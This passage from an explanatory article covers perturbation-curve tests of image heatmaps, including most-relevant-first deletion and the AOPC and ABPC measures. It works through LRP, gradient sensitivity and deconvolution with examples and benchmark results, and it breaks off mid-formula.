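# Perturbation curves for evaluating heatmaps: most-relevant-first deletion and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC)

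## Heatmaps and the idea of testing them by deletion

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "bus". These numbers don't show which parts of the picture led to them. A heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map) gives every pixel or region a value meant to measure how much it mattered for one of the outputs, and usually appears as a coloured overlay on the image.

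Perturbation curves are used to test heatmaps. The tester overwrites the regions that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, reruns the classifier after each step and plots the output. If the classifier relied on those regions, the curve should drop fast. The size of the drop, averaged over steps and images, is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Researchers have used it and related measures to rank heatmap methods since 2015. For example, *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses pixel flipping, the oldest form of the test, to compare a new heatmap method for the VMamba family of vision networks with an existing one, MambaLRP, on 1,000 images.

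A deletion test tracks the *score*, which is the classifier's output for one fixed class. The score can be either a logit or a probability. The logit is the raw value that the network's last layer produces for each class, and it can be any real number. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The choice matters because a class's probability can fall while its own logit stays the same, if another class's logit rises. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit for a related reason. When they searched for an image that scored high for a class, the search could raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' logits.

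### Why nobody can look up the right answer

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotations exist for where an object is, but not for what a network used to recognise it, because that evidence is internal to the model and may lie outside the annotated region. For example, a classifier might recognise cars partly by the road under them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses this case to argue against grading heatmaps by human-drawn boxes around objects, because a heatmap that correctly marked the road would lose points for it.

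Asking people to judge heatmaps by eye has the same problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to a person, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

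A heatmap can look sensible without explaining the classification. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with three heatmaps of the same handwritten "3". One is random noise. Another highlights the whole digit, which shows where the "3" is but doesn't explain the classification, because the inked pixels alone do not separate a "3" from an "8", which has much the same strokes and a few more. The third highlights the middle bar and also the blank area on the left, where an "8" would have ink. That blank area is part of the evidence for a "3", and an outline of the digit omits it.

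Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found the same gap on harder images in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They made heatmaps for a classifier of breast MRI scans, and in malignant cases most of the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the lesion. These methods looked about equally good by eye. The researchers then removed image patches in heatmap order and measured the area under the falling confidence curve, where a smaller area means a faster fall. The best two methods scored 0.336 and another scored 0.417, compared with 0.512 for removing patches at random. The classifier was right on only 57% of test cases, but this doesn't undermine the comparison, because a faithful heatmap should reflect the workings of a bad model as well as a good one.

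Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a further difficulty in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their heatmap for a picture of a cabbage butterfly marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may have used the leaf, or the heatmap method may have made a mistake, and we can't tell which from the picture alone. They could think of no empirical test that would distinguish faults in the model, faults in the method and side effects of altering the image, so they chose their method by mathematical axioms instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that the question of which of two heatmaps is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method makes its own assumptions about what "mattering" means.

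That seems right, but heatmaps can still be tested. A heatmap ranks regions, and people read the ranking as a claim about what the model depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such a claim can be tested by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the parts marked most relevant should change the decision, while erasing the least relevant should not. They also note that the test assumes different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. A deletion test is therefore a proxy for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the whole field as relying on proxies of this kind, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

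### Sensitivity, deconvolution and relevance propagation

Samek and colleagues compared three heatmap methods when they introduced the AOPC. All three work backwards through the network from the score to the pixels, but each passes back a different quantity.

*Sensitivity* sends back the gradient. For each pixel $p$ it takes the partial derivatives of the score $f(x)$ with respect to the pixel's three colour values and reduces them to one number with a norm:

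$$h_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \right\|_q$$

Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three ($q=\infty$), and Samek and colleagues also tried the Euclidean length ($q=2$). A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot. The norm discards the direction of that change, so the heatmap does not show whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class.

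*Deconvolution* comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) and runs a network's operations in reverse. Where the network kept only the largest of several neighbouring values (max pooling), the method returns the signal to that value's position. It then sets negative parts of the signal to zero and applies the network's own filters in transposed form. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing the gradient, except at the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit was active on the forward pass, whereas the deconvolution signal passes back if the signal itself is positive, so evidence against the class is lost. Samek and colleagues point out a worse defect in networks without pooling layers, where nothing in the backward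 pass depends on the particular image, so a rotated digit gets much the same heatmap as an upright one.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, treats the score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score and pass it down layer by layer under a conservation principle, which says that the total must stay the same:

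$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the pixels. To split a neuron's relevance among its inputs, LRP looks at what each input contributed on the way forward, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the input's activation times the connection weight. The *epsilon rule* shares relevance in proportion to these contributions:

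$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)} \, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ stops the fraction from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, at the price of losing some relevance on the way. The *alpha-beta rule* avoids the leak by sharing out positive and negative contributions separately:

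$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

A single neuron with two inputs illustrates the rules. Its inputs are 3 and 0.5, its weights are 2 and −4, and it has no bias term. The contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. A ReLU leaves this sum unchanged, and we use it as the score.

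| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (size of the gradient) | 2 | 4 | not conserved |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

Sensitivity ranks the second input highest and LRP ranks the first highest, but neither ranking is wrong. Changing the second input by 0.1 moves the score by 0.4, while the same change to the first moves it by only 0.2, as the gradient predicts. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score from 4 to 0, while setting the second to zero raises it to 6. According to Samek and colleagues, a gradient shows what change would make an image more or less like a car, while LRP tries to identify what in the image is evidence for a car. A deletion test measures something closer to what LRP measures.

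Conservation does not determine how the total is divided among the inputs. In the table, two of the LRP rows add up to 4 but give different shares. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a rule that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which is not a believable explanation for most problems. If the network has biases, the shares no longer add up to the exact total, because the bias terms absorb part of it. Checking whether the shares are right therefore requires a test other than conservation.

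Four later methods come up often in the comparisons:

- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline such as a black image to the real one, and multiplies by the difference between the two.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature its Shapley value, the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, over all orders in which features could become known.
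- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, sums the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient and keeping only the positive part.
- RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the score that the classifier gives each masked image.

### Pixel flipping on handwritten digits

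Researchers covered parts of images to see how a classifier's output changed before the AOPC was introduced. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still in view, the network predicted "tennis ball". Because they moved the square through every position, the experiment produced a new heatmap rather than testing an existing one.

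Bach and colleagues turned the idea into a test by using the heatmap to set the order in which pixels are changed. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and a network with three hidden layers of 1,296 rectified linear units that classified 99.2% of digits correctly. They scaled pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black, and nearly all pixels were close to one of these two values. To *flip* a pixel, they multiplied its value by −1, which swaps black and white. They computed the heatmaps with the plain proportional rule, which is the epsilon rule with ε = 0, and averaged the predictions over all the threes and fours in the test set, roughly a thousand of each.

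They first tested the counterintuitive claim that blank background can be evidence for a digit. When they flipped only background pixels, starting with those with the highest positive relevance, the prediction for the true digit fell quickly. In images of threes, the flips also filled in the missing strokes on the left, turning the threes into eights. For this reason, they did not grade heatmaps against the outline of the digit. They then flipped the highest-scoring pixels anywhere in the image, and the prediction again fell sharply. When they started instead with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero, it fell very slowly. The contrast held when they averaged over all ten digits and compared the true class with the strongest wrong one. Flipping the most relevant pixels first soon changed the predicted class.

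Bach and colleagues used a different set-up for the negatively scored pixels. They took images of a "3" but computed the heatmap for the class "8", so that negative values marked whatever contradicted an "8", and flipped the most negative pixels first. The prediction for "3" fell sharply, and for a range of intermediate steps the network classified the altered images as eights. This worked less well for images of a "4" with a heatmap for "9". The prediction for "4" collapsed, but the prediction for "9" rose only moderately, and the result looked to Bach and colleagues like a noisy blob on a stick. In single examples, removing the evidence for the predicted class changed the classification to various other classes, depending on how the digit was written, while removing the evidence against a chosen class changed it to that class.

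These are good results for LRP. The negative pixels are perhaps the strongest evidence, because a heatmap that only traced the ink could not have identified which pixels to change to turn a "3" into an "8". Still, Bach and colleagues called the analysis semi-quantitative. They read the curves by eye and did not test any other heatmap method the same way. They also admitted that the test was mildly biased in their favour, since recognising digits is a geometric task that a network learns well, perhaps much as people do.

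Flipping a pixel also does more than delete information, because it gives the pixel its opposite value. A flip in the gap of a "3" adds evidence for an "8" while removing evidence for the "3", so the fall in the score mixes the two effects. The network was at least trained on images with similar damage, in the form of 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which forces scattered pixels to black or white.

Photographs have no such convenient opposite. Bach and colleagues thought each category might need its own mask, since a grey box hides a flower well but barely hides a grey road or a koala's fur. Samek and colleagues, who included five of the six inventors of LRP, used a simpler method. They overwrote small square patches with random colours, whatever the picture showed, and summarised the resulting curve as a single number, the AOPC.

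## How the perturbation curve and its area are computed

Samek and colleagues generalised pixel flipping in two ways. Their version can delete any region of the image, and it can use any operation that destroys the information there, not just a black-white flip. The classifier is not retrained on the damaged images. The test requires a trained network, some images, a heatmap method and a replacement rule.

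### The procedure

For each image $x$, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image, choose one class and record its score $f(x)$. Samek and colleagues chose the class that the network predicted.
2. Compute the heatmap for that class, divide the image into regions and sort them by heatmap value, highest first. This gives an ordered list $r_1, r_2, \dots$
3. Overwrite $r_1$, run the classifier on the altered image and record the score of the same class.
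4. Overwrite $r_2$ as well, record the score again, and continue until $L$ regions are gone.
5. If the replacement values are random, repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh values and average the scores.

This order is called *most relevant first*, or MoRF. In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are a recursion:

$$x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(0)} = x, \qquad x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)} = g\!\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k-1)}, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L$$

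The replacement rule $g$ takes an image and a location and returns the image with that location overwritten. Each step starts from the previous altered image, so the changes accumulate. The ranking comes from the intact image and stays fixed throughout.

Plotting the score against $k$ gives the perturbation curve. The AOPC is the average drop from the original score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f\!\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(0)}\right) - f\!\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}\right) \right) \right\rangle$$

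The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The factor is $1/(L+1)$ because the sum has $L+1$ terms, including the one for $k=0$, where the drop is always zero. The original score is the same in every term, so it can come out of the sum:

$$\text{AOPC} = \left\langle f(x) - \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\!\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle$$

The AOPC is the original score minus the mean height of the curve. A high AOPC means the curve lies well below its starting point for most of its length.

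We can also write it in terms of the individual drops. Let $d_k$ be the fall in score caused by step $k$ alone. A fall at step 1 lowers the curve at every later step too, so it counts $L$ times, while a fall at the last step counts once:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} (L+1-k)\, d_k \right\rangle$$

This weighting is why the order of deletion matters even when every order ends with the same damaged image.

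Reversing the list gives *least relevant first*, or LeRF. A good heatmap should now produce a curve that stays high for a long time, because the first regions to go are the ones it ranked as unimportant. The *area between the perturbation curves*, or ABPC, combines the two orders. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, a benchmark of heatmap methods for models that read scanned documents, credit it to the 2017 journal version of the Samek paper and define it as

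$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f\!\left(x_{\text{LeRF}}^{(k)}\right) - f\!\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}\right) \right) \right\rangle$$

The ABPC is the AOPC for MoRF minus the same quantity for LeRF. The original score cancels, which leaves the mean height of the LeRF curve minus that of the MoRF curve. Some later papers call this area the symmetric relevance gain.

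### A worked example

Suppose an image has four regions and the classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.90. We delete the regions one at a time in three orders.

| Order | Intact | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Mean height | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| LeRF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.646 | 0.254 |
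| Random | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.520 | 0.380 |

For MoRF, the drops are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. They add up to 2.50, and dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.50. Subtracting the mean height of 0.40 from the starting score of 0.90 gives the same answer. The ABPC is 0.646 − 0.400 = 0.246.

All three orders end at 0.10 because they have removed the same four regions by then. With random replacement values, the end points would agree only on average. The total fall is 0.80 each time, and the orders differ only in how early it happens. The random order scores 0.38, about three quarters of the heatmap's 0.50, so most of the heatmap's score comes from damaging the image at all, and only 0.12 comes from damaging it in a better order than chance.

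If we stop the MoRF run after two deletions, the AOPC is (0 + 0.40 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.333, a third lower than before, even though the heatmap and classifier are the same. But the random order's AOPC is then 0.167, so the heatmap's lead over chance grows from 0.12 to 0.167, and the ABPC grows from 0.246 to 0.293. Late steps add to the AOPC because the score is low by then, but they add little to the gap between two curves, which have to converge at the end. An AOPC therefore can't be interpreted without its $L$, and Samek and colleagues plotted it as a function of $L$ instead of reporting one value.

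Papers also differ in how they calculate the area. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the zero term and divides by the number of deletions, which would turn our 0.50 into 0.625. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes the area under the curve by the trapezoidal rule, which would put the area over our curve at 0.525. Leaving out the zero term raises the result by only 1% with 100 steps, but by 11% with nine regions, which is about the number used in some of the tests on scans.

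### What the implementer has to decide

The formulas leave many choices unspecified. The German research centre DFKI keeps a catalogue of explanation metrics, and its entry on deletion tests covers dozens of papers that differ in deletion order, score, baseline and how they summarise the curve. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for heatmap studies that includes several of these choices, such as the exact output studied, what counts as a feature, and whether the values are signed or absolute. We discuss eight choices in turn.

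**Region size.** Samek and colleagues used non-overlapping squares of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. Heatmap methods often give a value per pixel, so the evaluator has to choose how to combine the values in each region. A plain sum favours large regions. Saifullah and colleagues, whose regions are whole words and image patches, scale the sum down in proportion to the region's size.

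The choice of regions can matter more than the heatmap. Brioso and colleagues explained a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans. They used KernelSHAP (a sampling approximation of SHAP) throughout, but divided the scans in three ways: whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ boundaries. Their score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the outlines before and after deletion overlap and equals 1 when they are identical. The AOPC was 0.20 for whole organs, 0.26 for the cut blocks and 0.99 for the regular blocks.

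A value of 0.99 means that the outline had almost completely disappeared from the first deletion onwards. The regular blocks cover more of the scan and can contain the tissue that the network is supposed to outline, so deleting one can remove the target. Brioso and colleagues therefore don't take the high value as a sign of better explanations, and they conclude that comparing AOPC across different divisions is not entirely fair. The experiment covered only eight scans, but the difference is nearly fivefold and has an obvious cause.

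**Number of steps.** Samek and colleagues deleted 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They considered only the top of the ranking important, since the order of the irrelevant regions hardly matters. Saifullah and colleagues deleted all the regions, 1% at a time, so that long and short documents got the same number of steps.

Lan and colleagues tested heatmaps over text for Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, on 350 questions about short passages. They deleted 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the passage's tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads). The passages averaged 169 tokens, so they deleted about 34 at the last point. Because these steps are uneven, a plain average over the points would give the early part of the curve too much weight, and the trapezoidal rule corrects for that.

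For very short inputs, researchers can set a separate cut-off for each part. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025) reports AOPC for a network that predicts whether an immune receptor binds a protein fragment. The cut-off is 7 for the fragment and 4 for each of the two receptor chains. On one of the paper's two datasets, its new method had the highest AOPC of the three methods on one receptor chain (0.048 against 0.034 and 0.033) and the lowest on the other (0.014 against 0.020 and 0.021).

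The perturbation curve can plot either the probability or the logit of a class. When the classifier is very confident, a large drop in the logit barely changes the probability. For example, if two classes have logits of 10 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.99995. If a deletion halves its logit to 5, the probability is still 0.993. However, logits have no fixed range, so a few images with large logits can dominate the average over a dataset.

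For this reason, some researchers rescale each curve before averaging. Lan and colleagues divide every value by the score of the intact input. Brioso and colleagues report each curve both raw and rescaled so that the intact scan scores 1 and the fully deleted scan scores 0, an approach similar to normalised AOPC.

A model that produces text or an outline may have no single class score, and the size of the result then depends heavily on which score is used instead. Lan and colleagues computed the ABPC for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, with several scores. It was 0.090 with the average logit and 0.323 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the new answer overlaps with the original. It was −0.126 with perplexity, which rises as the model becomes less sure of its text. With perplexity, a more negative ABPC is better.

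Samek and colleagues tracked the predicted class's score, so their test needs no labels and also works on images that the classifier gets wrong. Whichever class the tester picks, it has to stay the same along the whole curve. Recording the highest score at each step instead would hide a change from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog". The DFKI catalogue lists studies that repeat the test for every class, not just the predicted one.

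**Replacement rule.** Samek and colleagues replaced each region with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution and averaged the results over ten runs. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they didn't want a specialised way of removing information. Brioso and colleagues set deleted tissue to −1,024 on the CT density scale, the value of air. Lan and colleagues left each deleted token in place and blocked the model's attention to it, so that the other tokens kept their positions.

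To choose replacement values, Saifullah and colleagues replaced random selections of 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the regions with each candidate value and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. They kept the candidate that lowered accuracy least, reasoning that every candidate removes the information, so any extra loss probably comes from the input looking strange. For LayoutLMv3, which reads text, layout and image together, they kept the average colour for image patches, the model's own mask token for words and an all-zero vector for positions.

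Both Saifullah and colleagues and Brioso and colleagues use the same replacement value in the test as in the heatmap methods that work by deletion. Brioso and colleagues present this as consistency, since it tests the explanation under the operation that produced it. It probably also gives deletion-based methods an advantage over methods that don't use that value. In the document benchmark, occlusion, which is deletion-based, ranked as the most faithful method overall.

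**Subtracting the random baseline.** Samek and colleagues plotted every curve relative to random deletion, and Saifullah and colleagues rank methods by the MoRF value minus the random value after deleting everything. In our example, this difference is 0.12. For one classifier and one set of images, the subtraction lowers every method's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does show whether a heatmap does better than random deletion, and it makes comparisons between datasets depend less on how easily the classifier breaks down.

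The ABPC needs no such correction because the reverse of a random order is also random, so the expected gap is zero. Lan and colleagues checked this with pairs of random orders and found gaps between −0.011 and 0.003, depending on the score.

**Negative relevance.** When a heatmap has negative values, the tester must decide whether to rank regions by signed or absolute value. In a simple case, the score is the sum of three regions' contributions, +5, +1 and −4, so the intact image scores 2. Deleting a region removes its contribution.

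| Ranking | MoRF curve | AOPC | LeRF curve | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: +5, +1, −4 | 2, −3, −4, 0 | 3.25 | 2, 6, 5, 0 | 4.50 |
| By size: +5, −4, +1 | 2, −3, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 2, 1, 5, 0 | 2.00 |

The signed ranking does better on both measures because it deletes the counter-evidence last. "Least relevant" is a misleading name here, since the region with −4 matters a great deal, and deleting it first raises the LeRF curve to 6, well above where it started. A similar but small rise can happen in real models. When Lan and colleagues deleted the tokens that AttnLRP ranked lowest, the average logit rose to 1.005 times its original value. Sensitivity can't gain this advantage because its values have no sign.

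Every point on the curve requires one forward pass of the classifier, so each combination of method and order requires images × steps × repeats passes. For Samek and colleagues, this was 5,040 × 100 × 10, or about five million passes per ranking. They reported roughly 36 hours for two configurations on a workstation with 20 processor cores, and chose 5,040 images as a compromise between computing time and a representative sample.

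The number of model runs grows quickly when one input has many outputs to explain. In a scanned form, a model may label every word as a question, an answer or something else, and each label has its own heatmap. Saifullah and colleagues point out that tests which delete random sets of regions can reuse one run for all the labels, because the altered input is the same. MoRF curves can't share runs this way, because each heatmap has its own deletion order. A form with 200 words needs 200 curves, which at 100 steps each is 20,000 runs. With CT scans, even one curve can be slow because each step takes longer. In Brioso and colleagues' experiments, one altered scan took about four seconds, so a curve with 300 steps would take 20 minutes.

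### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Several other measures are rearrangements of the same curves. Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE with two areas, which Sarpong and Commey describe as follows. The *deletion* area is the area under the MoRF curve, so lower is better. Apart from differences in how the area is computed, it equals the original score minus the AOPC. For the *insertion* area, the tester starts from an image without information, such as a heavily blurred copy, and adds the regions back, most relevant first. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

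DFKI notes that inserting the most relevant regions first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first. In our example, an image that contains only the most relevant region is the same as one from which we have deleted the three least relevant, and it scores 0.55. Adding regions one by one gives 0.10, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which is the LeRF curve read backwards. The insertion area minus the deletion area is therefore the ABPC, provided both tests use the same replacement rule. If insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion replaces regions with grey, the tests use different images and the equality fails.

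Text researchers more often use *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, from the ERASER benchmark for language models. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after deleting the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except those tokens, so a small value is good. In the example with $k=2$, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Each corresponds to a single point on a curve. Averaging comprehensiveness over all values of $k$ from zero up gives the AOPC for MoRF, and averaging sufficiency the same way gives the AOPC for LeRF.

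| Measure | What it records | Better | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Average drop, top regions deleted first | Higher | 0.500 |
| Deletion area | Average score, top regions deleted first | Lower | 0.400 |
| Insertion area | Average score, top regions added first | Higher | 0.646 |
| ABPC | Average gap between LeRF and MoRF | Higher | 0.246 |
| Comprehensiveness, $k=2$ | Drop after deleting the top two | Higher | 0.600 |
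| Sufficiency, $k=2$ | Drop after keeping only the top two | Lower | 0.100 |

The names of these measures aren't used consistently. Saifullah and colleagues compute sufficiency as an area, adding the most relevant regions back first, and treat lower values as better. That makes sense if the area measures how far the score falls short of the original. If it measured the score itself, higher would be better.

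The two directions measure different things, and a heatmap can do well on one and badly on the other. According to DFKI, MoRF deletion tests whether the highlighted regions are necessary for the prediction, and LeRF deletion tests whether they are enough to sustain it. In a comparison by Lan and colleagues, the direction changes which of two methods ranks higher. Attention rollout multiplies a model's attention weights across layers, while AtMan suppresses attention to tokens and records the effect. When they deleted the highest-ranked tokens first, the average overlap with the original answer (ROUGE-L) was 0.783 for AtMan and 0.823 for rollout, so AtMan was better at finding tokens the model needed. When they deleted the lowest-ranked tokens first, the overlap was 0.838 for AtMan and 0.906 for rollout, so rollout was better at finding tokens the model could do without. AtMan would therefore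 rank higher by AOPC, but rollout ranks higher by ABPC (0.082 against 0.055), although the margins of error on those two figures overlap.

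## Benchmark comparisons: how layer-wise relevance propagation scored

LRP scored highest in the experiment that introduced the AOPC, and versions of it have done well in many comparisons since. But LRP is a family of rules whose scores differ widely, and researchers have often used a deletion test to choose a rule before comparing it with other methods on a similar test.

### The 2015 experiment

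Samek and colleagues used two networks that other researchers had trained, and left them unchanged. One, released with the MIT Places collection of scene photographs, recognises types of scene. The other, the Caffe reference model, recognises the object categories of ImageNet. They ran the scene network on 5,040 test images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another scene collection, using only categories that the network could recognise. They ran the object network on the first 5,040 images of ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set.

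They applied the procedure described earlier, with 100 noise-filled patches per image and ten repeats. Besides random order, they compared:

- sensitivity and deconvolution, each with two ways of combining the colour channels
- LRP with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = −1)
- LRP with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.01 and ε = 100)

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three image sets. Deconvolution came second, clearly above random order. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule, but Samek and colleagues had used the settings from the original LRP paper and expected the two rules to perform similarly after tuning. The methods ranked the same when they repeated the experiment with dropout switched on, which randomly disables some of the network's neurons.

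The size of the lead over random order depends on the images as well as the heatmap, and it was much larger on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene images. Samek and colleagues explained that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so a random patch is often relevant, while the background matters less in a photograph of an object.

Sensitivity beat random order on MIT Places, at least over the early steps, but fell below it on SUN397, although the network was the same. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the network having been trained on MIT Places, which left SUN397 images outside its training distribution. A gradient describes how the score changes very close to one image, and training does little to shape the score around images far from the training data. They argued that LRP and deconvolution suffer less because these methods capture more global features.

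This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and it does not fully explain why sensitivity scored below random order on SUN397. If the gradients were pure noise, sensitivity should have matched random order, so the method must have systematically given high ranks to patches that mattered less than average. The explanation also raises a problem for the test. If a network's gradients are unreliable on unfamiliar photographs, its scores may also be unreliable on photographs with 100 squares of coloured noise.

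Samek and colleagues also compared the file sizes of the heatmaps. They reasoned that a good heatmap marks the relevant regions and nothing else, so it should compress well. The table gives average sizes in kilobytes.

| Image set | Format | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
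| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order matches the AOPC ranking, and LRP's file was the smallest for almost every image. File size is weak evidence of faithfulness, though, because a blank heatmap would compress best while identifying no relevant pixels.

In their last experiment, they followed a network through its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that the AOPC rose with the network's accuracy. Since computing the AOPC needs no labels, they suggested that it might help to judge a network on unlabelled images. They called the result first evidence and left a proper study for later.

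A simpler explanation for at least part of the link is that a better-trained network usually gives its predictions higher scores, which leaves more room for the curve to fall. In the earlier four-region example, halving every probability would cut the AOPC from 0.50 to 0.25 and the lead over random order from 0.12 to 0.06, even though the heatmap would rank the regions in the same order. A rising AOPC during training can therefore reflect growing confidence, better heatmaps or both.

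### Whether the procedure favours LRP

Samek and colleagues argued that their test does not artificially favor LRP, because it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, an assumption unrelated to LRP's conservation principle. They thought the set-up put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because LRP treats a score of zero as maximal uncertainty, while they expected these networks to be most uncertain at some score above zero.

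Conservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high AOPC. The AOPC depends only on the order of the regions, so doubling every value in a heatmap breaks conservation but leaves the AOPC unchanged. The experiments in *MambaLIFT* support this. The relevance values from MambaLRP, the LRP version for Mamba networks, should add up to the logit, but on the smaller of two networks their sum was off by a median of 31%. MambaLRP still had the second-highest score of all the methods. The new method, MambaLIFT, conserves its total at every setting of its main parameter, but its score ranged from 2.79 to 4.10 depending on that setting.

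The procedure could still favour LRP in other ways. For example, deleting evidence is closer to what LRP measures than to the tiny changes that sensitivity measures, a difference that Samek and colleagues acknowledged. Sensitivity's low score shows that gradients are a poor guide to which patches to delete, but not that they fail to measure the effect of tiny changes. For the same reason, the result doesn't conflict with adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to the whole image flips the predicted class. Those changes follow a very particular direction, while the test overwrites patches with arbitrary colours.

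Unlike the other two methods, LRP gives signed values, which can raise the AOPC, as the example with contributions of +5, +1 and −4 showed. This is a real strength of LRP, but we can't tell from the 2015 experiment how much of LRP's lead it explains. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the ranking in *MambaLIFT* used only the size of each pixel's value, and MambaLRP still did far better than the gradient-based methods.

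The replacement colour may matter too. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive the epsilon rule by expanding each neuron's output around an input of zero, so zero acts as LRP's built-in reference. Consider a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. LRP gives pixel $i$ the relevance $w_i x_i$, and replacing the pixel with a value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i x_i - w_i r_i$$

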